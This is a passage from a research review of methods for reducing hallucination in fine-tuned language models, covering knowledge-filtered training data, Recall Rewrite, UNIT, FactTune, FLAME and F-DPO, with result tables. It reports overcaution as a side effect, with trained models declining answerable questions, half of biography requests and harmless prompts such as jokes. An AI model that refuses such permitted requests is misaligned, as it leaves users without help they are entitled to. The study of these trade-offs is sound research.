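The two MMLU results are harder to reconcile. Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points in the FINCH experiments, while a Qwen3-4B model lost none in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The length of training is a likely reason. Shi and colleagues went through their data once, at a low learning rate, and their models gained only about 15 points on questions about the new facts. Prashant and colleagues allowed up to five passes and chose the learning rate at which the models learned the most. Models learn a format in the first pass or two and lose old facts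 later, as they learn the new ones, so Shi and colleagues may have stopped before most of that loss could occur.

The proposed remedy, InstructReplay, resembles self-distillation but applies the penalty to different text. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once, and these answers are saved. Each training step mixes them with new facts, and the penalty keeps the model's next-word probabilities on the saved answers close to the original model's. With this method, the average decline over the five tests shrank from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts as well as before (a gain of 15.5 points, compared with 15.2). The tests resemble the replayed instructions in kind, so the method may protect other abilities less well.

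When Shi and colleagues applied the same penalty to the short factual answers instead, as Kaplan and colleagues do, the average decline was still 20.6 points, and the IFEval score fell by 43 points. The penalty worked for Kaplan and colleagues because their main test questions were the same kind as their training questions. It seems to protect a model mainly on the kind of text it is applied to. Self-distillation on short questions may therefore preserve short factual answers while longer answers still get worse.

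## Limiting training answers to what the model already knows

Self-distillation and similar methods leave new facts in the training data and limit how those facts change the model. Developers can also edit the data so that its answers contain only claims the model already knows. This requires a way to tell which claims in a long answer the model knows, and cutting the rest makes the answers shorter.

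### Well-known facts as training data

Even among facts that a model met in pretraining, some are better to train on than others. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them into a half about popular subjects, such as Chrysler, and a half about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail them. Accuracy was 20.1% before fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular test subjects, but the one trained on popular subjects did better on the less popular ones.

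Ghosal and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can answer. Asked for someone's occupation, it can use what it has stored about the name, or it can ignore the name and give a typical occupation. They analyzed this mathematically in a transformer with a single layer, a much simplified language model. A fact's salience measures how strongly the stored information about the subject points to the right answer. The model gets a fact wrong once its attention to the subject falls below a constant divided by the fact's salience, so as attention falls, it gets poorly stored facts wrong first.

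A training step raises attention to the subject if the subject predicts the answer better than the question type does, and lowers it otherwise. All questions about occupations share a question type, so a step on one obscure actor also lowers attention to every other name. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, attention to the subject was indeed lower after training on the more obscure half of the data.

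This is a form of learned guessing. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues supported interference over that explanation, but they tested facts the model knew very well, which are the hardest to suppress according to Ghosal and colleagues. Both explanations could therefore hold, for different facts.

The account also predicts that well-known facts offset the harm from obscure ones. In the larger tests by Ghosal and colleagues, training on a random half of the data gave only slightly worse results than training on the popular half. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that replacing known facts with unknown ones lowered accuracy much faster if no known facts of the same type remained in the data.

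Including obscure facts in the training data sometimes lowered accuracy. On history questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data most familiar to it, 58.8% after training on all of it and 55.6% after training on the least familiar half.

### The cost in helpfulness

Long answers are harder to filter because one paragraph can mix known and unknown claims. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, split each training answer into claims and used the probabilities the model gave to each claim's words to measure its confidence in that claim. They labelled the quarter of claims in which the model was least confident as uncertain. For one version of the training data, they removed these claims and had GPT-4o combine the rest into a new answer. Later papers call this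 filter UNIT-cut. Wu and colleagues recommend a different method, UNIT, which keeps the uncertain claims and flags them.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on varying amounts of LFRQA, a set of detailed human-written answers full of niche knowledge, then had it write biographies and descriptions of subjects from WildHallucinations. Raising the share of LFRQA used from 10% to 100% lowered the share of true claims in the biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the uncertain claims removed, more data made the model more truthful, so the amount of training did not itself cause the drop. The models went through the data only three times, a stage at which Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown facts in short answers did almost no harm.

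GPT-4o measured helpfulness by comparing each model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA, a small set of answers chosen for their helpfulness. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. Adding LIMA to 40% of LFRQA raised helpfulness on biographies from 15.6 to 29.9 and lowered the share of true claims from 53.4% to 47.5%. Removing the uncertain claims made the models more truthful and less helpful. Both changes had a p-value of 1 in 65,536, the smallest possible with 16 one-sided comparisons, which implies that all 16 went in the same direction.

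These measures show a real trade-off, but their design makes it look larger. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard truthfulness, so an invented detail could raise an answer's helpfulness score. Adding unfamiliar data also doesn't always increase helpfulness. When the share of LFRQA rose from 10 to 100%, helpfulness on biographies fell from 22.1 to 15.6, and the truth score fell too.

### How Recall Rewrite works

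Confidence in the wording of a claim is an indirect sign of knowledge, since the model may know a fact but find the phrasing odd. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ask the model instead. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses the base model, meaning the model as it stands before fine-tuning, and a stronger helper model (GPT-5 mini):

1. The helper splits a training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the question.
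2. For each remaining claim, the helper writes five questions that can stand on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness.
4. The helper marks each of the ten answers as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got an agreeing answer and at most two got a contradicting one.
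6. The helper rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it substitutes a sentence saying that it has insufficient information to answer.

Becker and colleagues require two agreeing questions because a single question may reveal the answer. They allow some contradictions because a loosely worded question can have several right answers.

They applied the method to 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. About 79% of the claims that needed knowledge passed. The average answer shrank from 18.5 to 16.5 claims, and 302 answers became abstentions. Using the helper model cost only $44 for this small set, but the cost would add up over a full instruction-tuning collection.

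The filter removes claims the model cannot recall, even true ones. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers gave 27%, dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the filter removed the claim. The filter also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania in 1596 because the model named a wrong city in response to three questions, although nine of its ten answers gave the right year. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answer.

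Evidence Rewrite, the second method that Becker and colleagues propose, starts with the base model's own answer. A fact-checking program compares each claim with Wikipedia, and a helper model rewrites the answer using only the supported claims. These claims are true as far as the checker can tell, but the model may have guessed some of them. The method also leaves out anything the model knew but didn't write. FLAME, an older method, trains on the model's own answers without checking them. NOVA, the filter in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), selects whole examples by how familiar they are to the model and doesn't rewrite them.

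### Higher precision and far more abstentions

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each version of the OpenAssistant data. The table shows the results for 500 biographies, with TruthfulQA in the last column. Factual precision covers only the biographies the model wrote. Their version of FActScore counts an abstention as fully supported, whereas the original leaves abstentions out. The column after FActScore gives the score with each abstention counted as zero.

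| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Factual precision | FActScore | FActScore, abstentions as zero | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ordinary SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 33.3 | 54.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 38.7 | 52.2 |
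| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 26.0 | 55.5 |

Recall Rewrite more than doubles the FActScore, but mostly because the model declines to write half the biographies. When abstentions are scored as zero, Recall Rewrite falls from first place to last, and UNIT-cut comes first. Neither scoring method is neutral, because the first gives an abstention the same score as a perfect biography and the second gives it the same score as an entirely false one.

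The rise in precision from 36.0% to 56.2% is partly due to the two models writing about different people. On the 248 people both described, ordinary SFT produced an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (49% precision), while Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims (56%). So about 12 of the 20 points came from skipping people the model knew little about, and about 8 from more accurate biographies of the others.

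Abstaining on those people was mostly sensible, because for 224 of the 252, fewer than 40% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, that model described an invented Swedish singer. The Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was the only one of the 252 whom it described mostly correctly.

In total, Recall Rewrite reduced the number of false claims by about 7,000 and the number of true claims by about 2,500, judging by the supported claims and precision in the table. It was therefore worthwhile if a false claim does more than about a third as much harm as a true one does good.

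The trade-off was worse on 500 subjects from WildHallucinations, which the model knew better. Precision rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and abstentions rose from 2 to 55. The model made about 1,900 fewer true claims and about 1,300 fewer false ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a true claim does good. The model declined to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although all 21 claims about it from the model trained with ordinary SFT were correct.

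Much of the model's caution came from the 302 abstentions in the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but used only 100 abstentions, the model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252. Precision was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut, and FActScore was 49.7. A stricter filter, which required two agreeing answers to each of three questions, raised precision to 49.8%. Asking the model what it knows therefore had a clear advantage for biographies over measuring its confidence only when the filter was stricter or the data contained more abstentions.

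OLMo 3 7B, from another developer, changed in the same direction. Its biography FActScore rose from 35.2 to 56.6 and its precision from 37.3% to 47.3%. But its abstentions also rose, from 3 to 120, and its supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

Losing this much detail may be avoidable. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B declined to write 243 biographies, nearly as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 supported claims with a precision of 60.5%. Its developer, Alibaba, used more data and further training stages, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

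None of the methods changed the TruthfulQA score much. MC2 rose by 1.1 points with Recall Rewrite and fell by 1.8 with UNIT-cut and 2.2 with Evidence Rewrite, although the latter two raised FActScore. Becker and colleagues describe MC2 as the percentage of questions on which the model identifies all the correct answers, which matches neither definition given earlier, but they ran it from a standard test package. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for abstaining, which is mainly what Recall Rewrite taught the model to do. Filtering by knowledge also does little about imitative falsehoods, because a model can recall a popular misconception as consistently as a fact. If a training answer repeats a misconception that the model recalls consistently, the claim passes the filter.

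Some abstentions were unrelated to missing knowledge. The helper had replaced a few training answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with abstentions, and the fine-tuned model then declined 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Those 30 abstentions account for its entire loss of 3.2 points on that test. Becker and colleagues suggest letting the helper abstain only when it has removed at least one claim, which would have prevented 7 of the 302 abstentions. In another 114, the helper had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, so a stricter rule might help more.

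### Varying the share of known claims

Filtering changes the share of known claims, but also the length of the answers and the number of abstentions. To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 abstentions. They varied only which claims they kept in the ordinary answers: known ones, equal numbers of known and unknown ones, or unknown ones. Claims that need no stored knowledge stayed in all three sets. The results are again for 500 biographies.

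| Known share of the factual claims | Claims per training answer | Abstentions | Supported claims | Factual precision | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

This is the best evidence that unknown claims themselves cause the harm. The number of claims per answer still varied, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones, but that probably doesn't explain the effect. Models trained on longer answers tend to write more and make more errors, but here the model trained on the longest answers was the most precise.

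Half the amount of unknown claims did as much harm as the full amount, which seems at odds with the finding that well-known facts offset obscure ones. The explanation probably lies in the abstentions, since all three models were trained on 302 of them but only the first learned to abstain often. If the ordinary answers contain only known claims, the model can learn to answer on known subjects and abstain on others. Once those answers also contain unknown claims, the training examples no longer consistently pair unknown material with abstention. The pattern was weaker on WildHallucinations, where the three models had precision of 84.7, 78.7 and 79.0% and abstained 97, 45 and 22 times.

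Biographies test abstention only indirectly, so Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise (FalseQA), some ask about invented concepts (NEC), and some are real questions with a noun replaced by an invented word (RefuNQ). The shares in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

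| Test | Unanswerable questions declined: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On NEC and RefuNQ, correct abstentions increased more than incorrect ones, and the share of correct decisions rose by about 4 and 3 points respectively. On FalseQA, that share fell by about 2 points. The model therefore became somewhat better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions on two of the three tests, but a good part of the change is a general readiness to decline. The F1 score that Becker and colleagues emphasise rose on all three because it gives no credit for answering an answerable question.

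### Human-written and model-generated text

If claims a model doesn't know do more harm in training than false ones, the model might learn more from its own flawed writing than from an encyclopedia. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms, using three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. One set of training texts came from Wikipedia, and each model wrote another set about the same subjects.

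They then compared ways of filtering the claims. The external filter kept the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter was a probe that the researchers had trained on separate subjects to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a claim is supported. A random filter served as a control. Shorter texts tend to be more accurate, so for each subject they kept the same number of claims under every filter. The table gives the factual precision of Mistral-7B.

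| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own, random filter | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Training on the model's own text worked better than training on Wikipedia, even when the same kind of probe had filtered both. On plots, training on Wikipedia lowered the precision of two of the three models: Llama-2's fell from 47.4 to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7 to 21.4%. The comparison is flawed, though, because there were ten generated texts for each Wikipedia text and the researchers trained on Wikipedia for ten times as many steps, so each Wikipedia text appeared far more often in training. Models learn new facts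 through such repetition, which is when the harm begins.

The random control shows how much of an improvement can come from shorter answers. Training Mistral on randomly chosen claims produced about half of the total gain on biographies, about two thirds on plots and about a fifth on medical terms. Before fine-tuning, its biographies averaged 63 claims, of which roughly 19 were supported. After training with the internal filter, they averaged 10.5 claims, of which roughly 8 were supported, and the model declined 29% of the requests. Precision therefore more than doubled, but the number of supported claims per biography fell by more than half.

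The internal filter did better than the external one in nearly every comparison, by up to 8 points, although the external filter produced more accurate training text. The researchers conclude that a model's own beliefs are a good guide to what it should learn from. But the claims that only the internal filter kept were usually shorter and less specific, and vague claims are easier to get right. The researchers equalised the number of claims but not how specific each one was. The internal filter was also a probe trained on labels from the external checker, so "belief" overstates what it measures. The same checker graded the final results, and it agreed with human labels on only 83% of claims in a separate test.

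Training on one subject mostly helped with the others. Mistral scored 13.6% on plots before training, 59.7% after training on biographies, and 70.9% after training on plots. The plot-trained model scored 68.6% on biographies but declined to write 45% of them. Llama-2 did not always benefit. After training on medical terms, it scored 46.4% on plots, slightly below the untrained model. These tests had no random control, so some of the improvement on other subjects may have come simply from writing less.

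### Keeping uncertain claims in the training text

Because all of these filters remove detail, some researchers leave the doubtful claims in. UNIT ends each training answer with a list of the claims the model was uncertain about, so that the model learns to answer in full and then flag its weak points. Wu and colleagues found no significant change in the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers themselves, but the flags were of little use as a warning. The researchers scored the flags by averaging the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored 50.5 to 54.7%. Even the best possible cut-off on the confidence measure would have given only about 62%, so better training alone could not have made the flags reliable.

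PRISM, a method developed at Tencent (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), changes the loss instead. It starts from labels that mark which parts of a training answer state facts and how well supported each sentence is. These labels don't show whether the model already knows the facts. At risky words, PRISM adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the word in the training answer. The ordinary loss pushes *p* towards 1 and the penalty holds it back, so the model learns the sentence with less confidence.

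The penalty applies only if the word is the model's first choice and would remain so after a planned reduction. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.80, its nearest rival has 0.10, and the risk label sets a reduction of one half. The word would drop to 0.40 and the rival would rise to 0.30, so the penalty applies. If the rival had started at 0.15, it would have risen to 0.45 and overtaken the word, so the penalty would not apply. Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than with ordinary SFT, but there was again a trade-off, this time between factual scores and general ability, and the penalty worked best at a low weight.

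## Preference training for factual claims and its effect on TruthfulQA

A filtered training set gives the model only answers to imitate, while preference training also gives it answers to avoid, because each pair contains a better response and a worse one. What the model learns depends on how the pairs were ranked. Most preference data record which response people or a judge model preferred, and either can prefer a fluent, confident error to a correct answer.

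### The effect of ordinary preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small, early models on about 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's general helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the better responses through SFT, then trained on the pairs with either DPO or PPO, an older method that fits a separate reward model to the pairs and uses reinforcement learning to raise the score it gives. On TruthfulQA, where the models chose from four or five options per question, they lost about a quarter of their accuracy on average, and most of the loss came from SFT. A drop in TruthfulQA score after "preference training" may therefore be due to the SFT that came before it.

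### How to build a factuality pair

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ranked responses by an estimate of their truth. Their method, FactTune, needs no human labels:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of the same person, with some randomness.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims.
3. A program scores each claim, and the biography's score is the average.
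4. For every two biographies of the person, the one with the higher score becomes the better response. Ties drop out.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320.

Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. The reference-based score checks each claim against Wikipedia. The confidence-based score uses no outside text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a small Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that give the most common response. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they match the claim. If 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", a claim that Ma plays the flute still scores 95%.

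The model then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, −log σ(β*m*), where *m* = *r*(better) − *r*(worse) is how much more training has raised the log probability of the better biography than that of the worse one. Since *r* measures only the change from the starting model, a biography doesn't score higher for having been likely before training.

Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to βσ(−β*m*). At the start, *m* is 0 and σ(−β*m*) is 0.5. With β at 0.1, σ(−β*m*) falls to 0.007 by the time *m* reaches 50, and the pair has almost no further effect. A larger β makes the effect fade after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss does not score individual claims, so if the better biography has three errors and the worse one has six, training favours the three errors along with everything else in the better text.

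Training Llama-2-7B on reference-based pairs raised the number of correct claims per biography from 12.2 after SFT to 17.1 and cut the number of wrong ones from 5.2 to 2.0. Confidence-based pairs cut errors about as much, to 2.1, but correct claims fell slightly, to 11.3. On questions about medical conditions, reference-based pairs roughly halved the errors, from 6.8 to 3.5, without loss of detail. Training and testing used the same kind of score, so the model could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. But human checkers found a similar gain for Llama-1, rating 58% of the claims in its biographies as correct before preference training and 85% after. Tian and colleagues tested only the two kinds of text they had trained on, and did not use TruthfulQA.

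### FLAME: separate pairs for facts and for helpfulness

A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to add factuality pairs without making such an assistant less helpful. In a small initial trial, a Llama-2-7B model wrote more accurate biographies when given retrieved Wikipedia passages (a FActScore of 55.4 against 39.1). But when they used these biographies as the better responses and the model's unaided ones as the worse, DPO lowered the score from 39.1 to 23.5. When the model wrote both responses without retrieval and FActScore ranked them, DPO raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6. They concluded that training text should stay within what the model already knows, which later work on SFT also suggests.

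FLAME applies this to Llama-2-70B in two stages. The model first sorts instructions by whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia; of 3,200 training instructions, 1,013 did. In SFT, it imitates its own earlier answers to these and human answers to the rest. In the preference stage, it writes four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions, and two rewards rank them separately:

- For every instruction, the model itself grades the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The best and the worst form a helpfulness pair.
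- For fact-seeking instructions, a checker with retrieved passages computes the share of correct claims. The most and least accurate responses form a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point.

This gave 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, and training drew equally from both sets. The table shows results for 183 biographies and for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 picks the better of two models' responses. The baseline in every comparison is the model trained with ordinary SFT and helpfulness pairs.

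| SFT | Preference pairs | AlpacaEval wins | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary | Factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary | Both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
| FLAME | None | 29.1% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
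| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Training the ordinary model on helpfulness pairs added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography. Training on factuality pairs alone had the opposite effect, and the resulting model won fewer comparisons. The full method (last row) produced slightly more true claims than the ordinary pipeline (second row) and 6.5 fewer false ones. Its win rate of 51.2% on 805 instructions is within chance variation of 50%.

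The SFT stage produced most of the gain on biographies, raising the FActScore from 42.3 to 46.3, while the factuality pairs added only 1.6 points. The pairs contributed more on AlpacaEval's fact-seeking instructions, where the new SFT raised the score from 41.6 to 43.9 and the pairs raised it further to 48.7. These results may not hold for other models. A later comparison of five methods failed to reproduce the helpfulness claim, and Becker and colleagues saw no gain in biography precision when they trained Qwen3-4B on SFT data like FLAME's.

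On TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues scored written answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the words and phrases an answer shares with the reference answers. After ordinary SFT, training on helpfulness pairs lowered BLEU from 0.37 to 0.03 but raised ROUGE from 0.20 to 0.54, so the scores don't show whether ordinary preference training did harm. Lin and colleagues suspect that differences in answer length explain the conflicting results. Adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs raised both scores. After ordinary SFT, BLEU rose from 0.03 to 0.15 and ROUGE from 0.54 to 0.80; after FLAME's SFT, BLEU rose from 0.07 to 0.20 and ROUGE from 0.91 to 0.96. These results favour factuality pairs, but word overlap is poor evidence of truth, because a false answer can differ from a true one by a single "not".

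Lin and colleagues tested whether the sorting matters by leaving it out. In SFT, this lowered both the model's win rate against the ordinary SFT model, from 51.2 to 47.6%, and its FActScore, from 49.5 to 48.4. In the preference stage, starting from ordinary SFT, the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8%, but the FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8. The model without sorting wrote two fewer true claims and five fewer false ones per biography. Sorting in that stage therefore moves the model towards helpfulness, but the trade-off remains. A finer sort, in which the checker skipped sentences that seemed to state no facts, lowered the FActScore to 42.9, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences stated facts.

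The evidence for separate rewards is weaker. Choosing the factuality pairs by a weighted sum of both grades gave a win rate of 50.1% and a FActScore of 45.1, nearly the same as the results with separate rewards.

### F-DPO: correcting existing preference pairs

FactTune and FLAME generate new preference pairs, whereas Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct existing general preference data in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. GPT-4o-mini assigns each response a label *h* of 0 if it is factual or 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the other is factual, the researchers swap their rankings. To add hallucinated examples, they also have a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers. In 20,000 of the final 45,000 pairs, the preferred response is factual and the other is hallucinated.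 Both responses are factual in another 15,000 pairs and hallucinated in the remaining 10,000.

Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss to

−log σ( β(*m* − λΔ*h*) )

where Δ*h* is the label of the worse response minus that of the better one, and λ is a penalty, set at 100 in the main experiments. If both responses have the same label, Δ*h* is 0 and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. If only the worse one is hallucinated, Δ*h* is 1, and the factual response has to get 100 further ahead to reach the same loss. Suppose β is 0.1, as in FLAME. At the start, the factor σ in the force is then almost 1 instead of one half. At an *m* of 50 it is still 99%, where ordinary DPO has dropped to 0.7%. The penalty therefore does little to the initial push, at most doubling it, but keeps the push going long after ordinary DPO would have let go. It also loosens the model's tie to its starting point on these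 pairs.

The formula also explains why the penalty helps even without swapping. When a pair wrongly marks the hallucinated response as preferred, Δ*h* is −1, so the loss starts close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the reported hallucination rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the penalty alone and 0.8% with both.

This rate is the share of responses to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models tested. F-DPO lowered it in six of the seven, including Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, F-DPO raised it from 9.8% to 11.6%.

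The rate is a rough measure of hallucination. The judge looks nothing up, and its instructions include "You are NOT a harsh critic", so a response with a few errors can pass. Its scores also depend on more than factual accuracy. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the judge gave 1 for factuality to the model that complied and 9 to the model that refused, citing ethics and legality. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses judged unhelpful fell almost in parallel with the hallucination rate, from 49.2% to 12.4%, which suggests that its replies improved generally. The same judge model had labelled the training data, where it also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues report good agreement with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but this does not separate the effect of factual accuracy from these other influences.

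Hallucination rates changed little on AlpacaEval, which is outside the training data. They fell slightly for four models and rose slightly for three. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

TruthfulQA gave a larger gain. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the only model tested on it.

| Training | MC1 | MC2 | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.315 |
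| SFT | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.142 | 0.363 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.105 | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.099 | 0.306 |

Ordinary DPO lowered MC1 by 2.8 points and left MC2 about the same, so the evidence that it harms truthfulness is weak. SFT did far more damage, as it did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. F-DPO raised MC1 by 8.5 points and MC2 by 17.4, but the written answers became slightly less similar to the true reference answers. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise wording. They did not have a judge assess whether the written answers were true.

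F-DPO might raise the multiple-choice scores in particular because many of its pairs set factual answers against corrupted versions of them, which is close to the comparison that MC1 makes. Such scores can rise without much change in what the model writes. The scores also need checking. The paper reports a third multiple-choice score, MC3, which should follow a different rule but equals MC1 in every row. Chaduvula and colleagues also say they used 500 questions, on which a single run can give an MC1 of 0.584 or 0.586 but not 0.585.

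### Gains that stay within the training task

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Under-Alignment*, 2024) tested whether preference pairs made from biographies also help with other tasks. They trained two chat models on about 2,700 such pairs each, using DPO and four related methods. They then tested the models on other biographies, open-ended requests for information, questions with a false premise and short questions about well-known people.

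To improve the results, the researchers added preference pairs about single facts. They took claims from the biographies, asked the model several times whether each was true, and kept the claims for which its answers were inconsistent. In each pair, the correct verdict was the preferred response and the incorrect verdict was the rejected one. As a control, they made pairs from right and wrong answers to quiz questions about the same people. The table shows the results with DPO. The first two tests are scored with FActScore and the last two by accuracy.

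| Model | Training pairs | Biographies | Open-ended | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| | Biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| | With true-or-false pairs | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| | With quiz pairs | 87.5 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| | Biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
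| | With true-or-false pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| | With quiz pairs | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 |

Training on biography pairs raised scores for long texts by 2 to 6 points and lowered accuracy on short questions by 3 to 4. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to too small a change in the model. They fed the trained Llama-2's responses back into the original model and counted the words the original model would have ranked lower. These words were less than a third as common in the open-ended answers as in the biographies.

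That may explain the small gain on open-ended requests, but it does not explain the losses. Llama-3 lost 27 points on questions with false premises, and Llama-2's accuracy on short questions fell sharply as the number of biography pairs grew.

The quiz pairs show a trade-off between factuality and truthfulness more clearly than the biographies do. Compared with biography pairs alone, they raised accuracy on short questions and lowered it on questions with false premises, for both models and all five training methods. This is probably because the better response in a quiz pair always answers the question as asked, so the model learns to accept the question's premise. The true-or-false pairs, in which the right response is sometimes "false", raised accuracy on false premises under all five methods for Llama-3 but only two for Llama-2. With CPO, a variant of DPO, Llama-3's accuracy rose from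 59.9% to 92.4%.

### Gains beyond the training task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got broader gains with short questions in *Self-Memory Alignment*, which aims to make a model use its existing knowledge more precisely. GPT-4 wrote 181,000 Chinese questions, each with one short answer, from online encyclopedia entries with at least half a million views. The model being trained answered each question eight times, and another model compared its answers with the reference. Right and wrong answers were then paired for DPO.

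Zhang and colleagues trained on 24,000 of the questions and tested on others from the same set and on six further benchmarks. These six covered popular misconceptions in English and Chinese, multiple-choice knowledge, the recognition of hallucinated answers, general skills and helpfulness. Qwen2-7B and an older model, Baichuan1, improved on all seven tests. For comparison, they also trained both models with FactTune and FLAME. Averaged over the tests other than helpfulness, Qwen2's score rose by 2.2 points with training on short questions and 0.2 with FactTune, and stayed the same with FLAME. FLAME did best on helpfulness, with a 68% win rate over the untrained model, compared with 58% for short questions.

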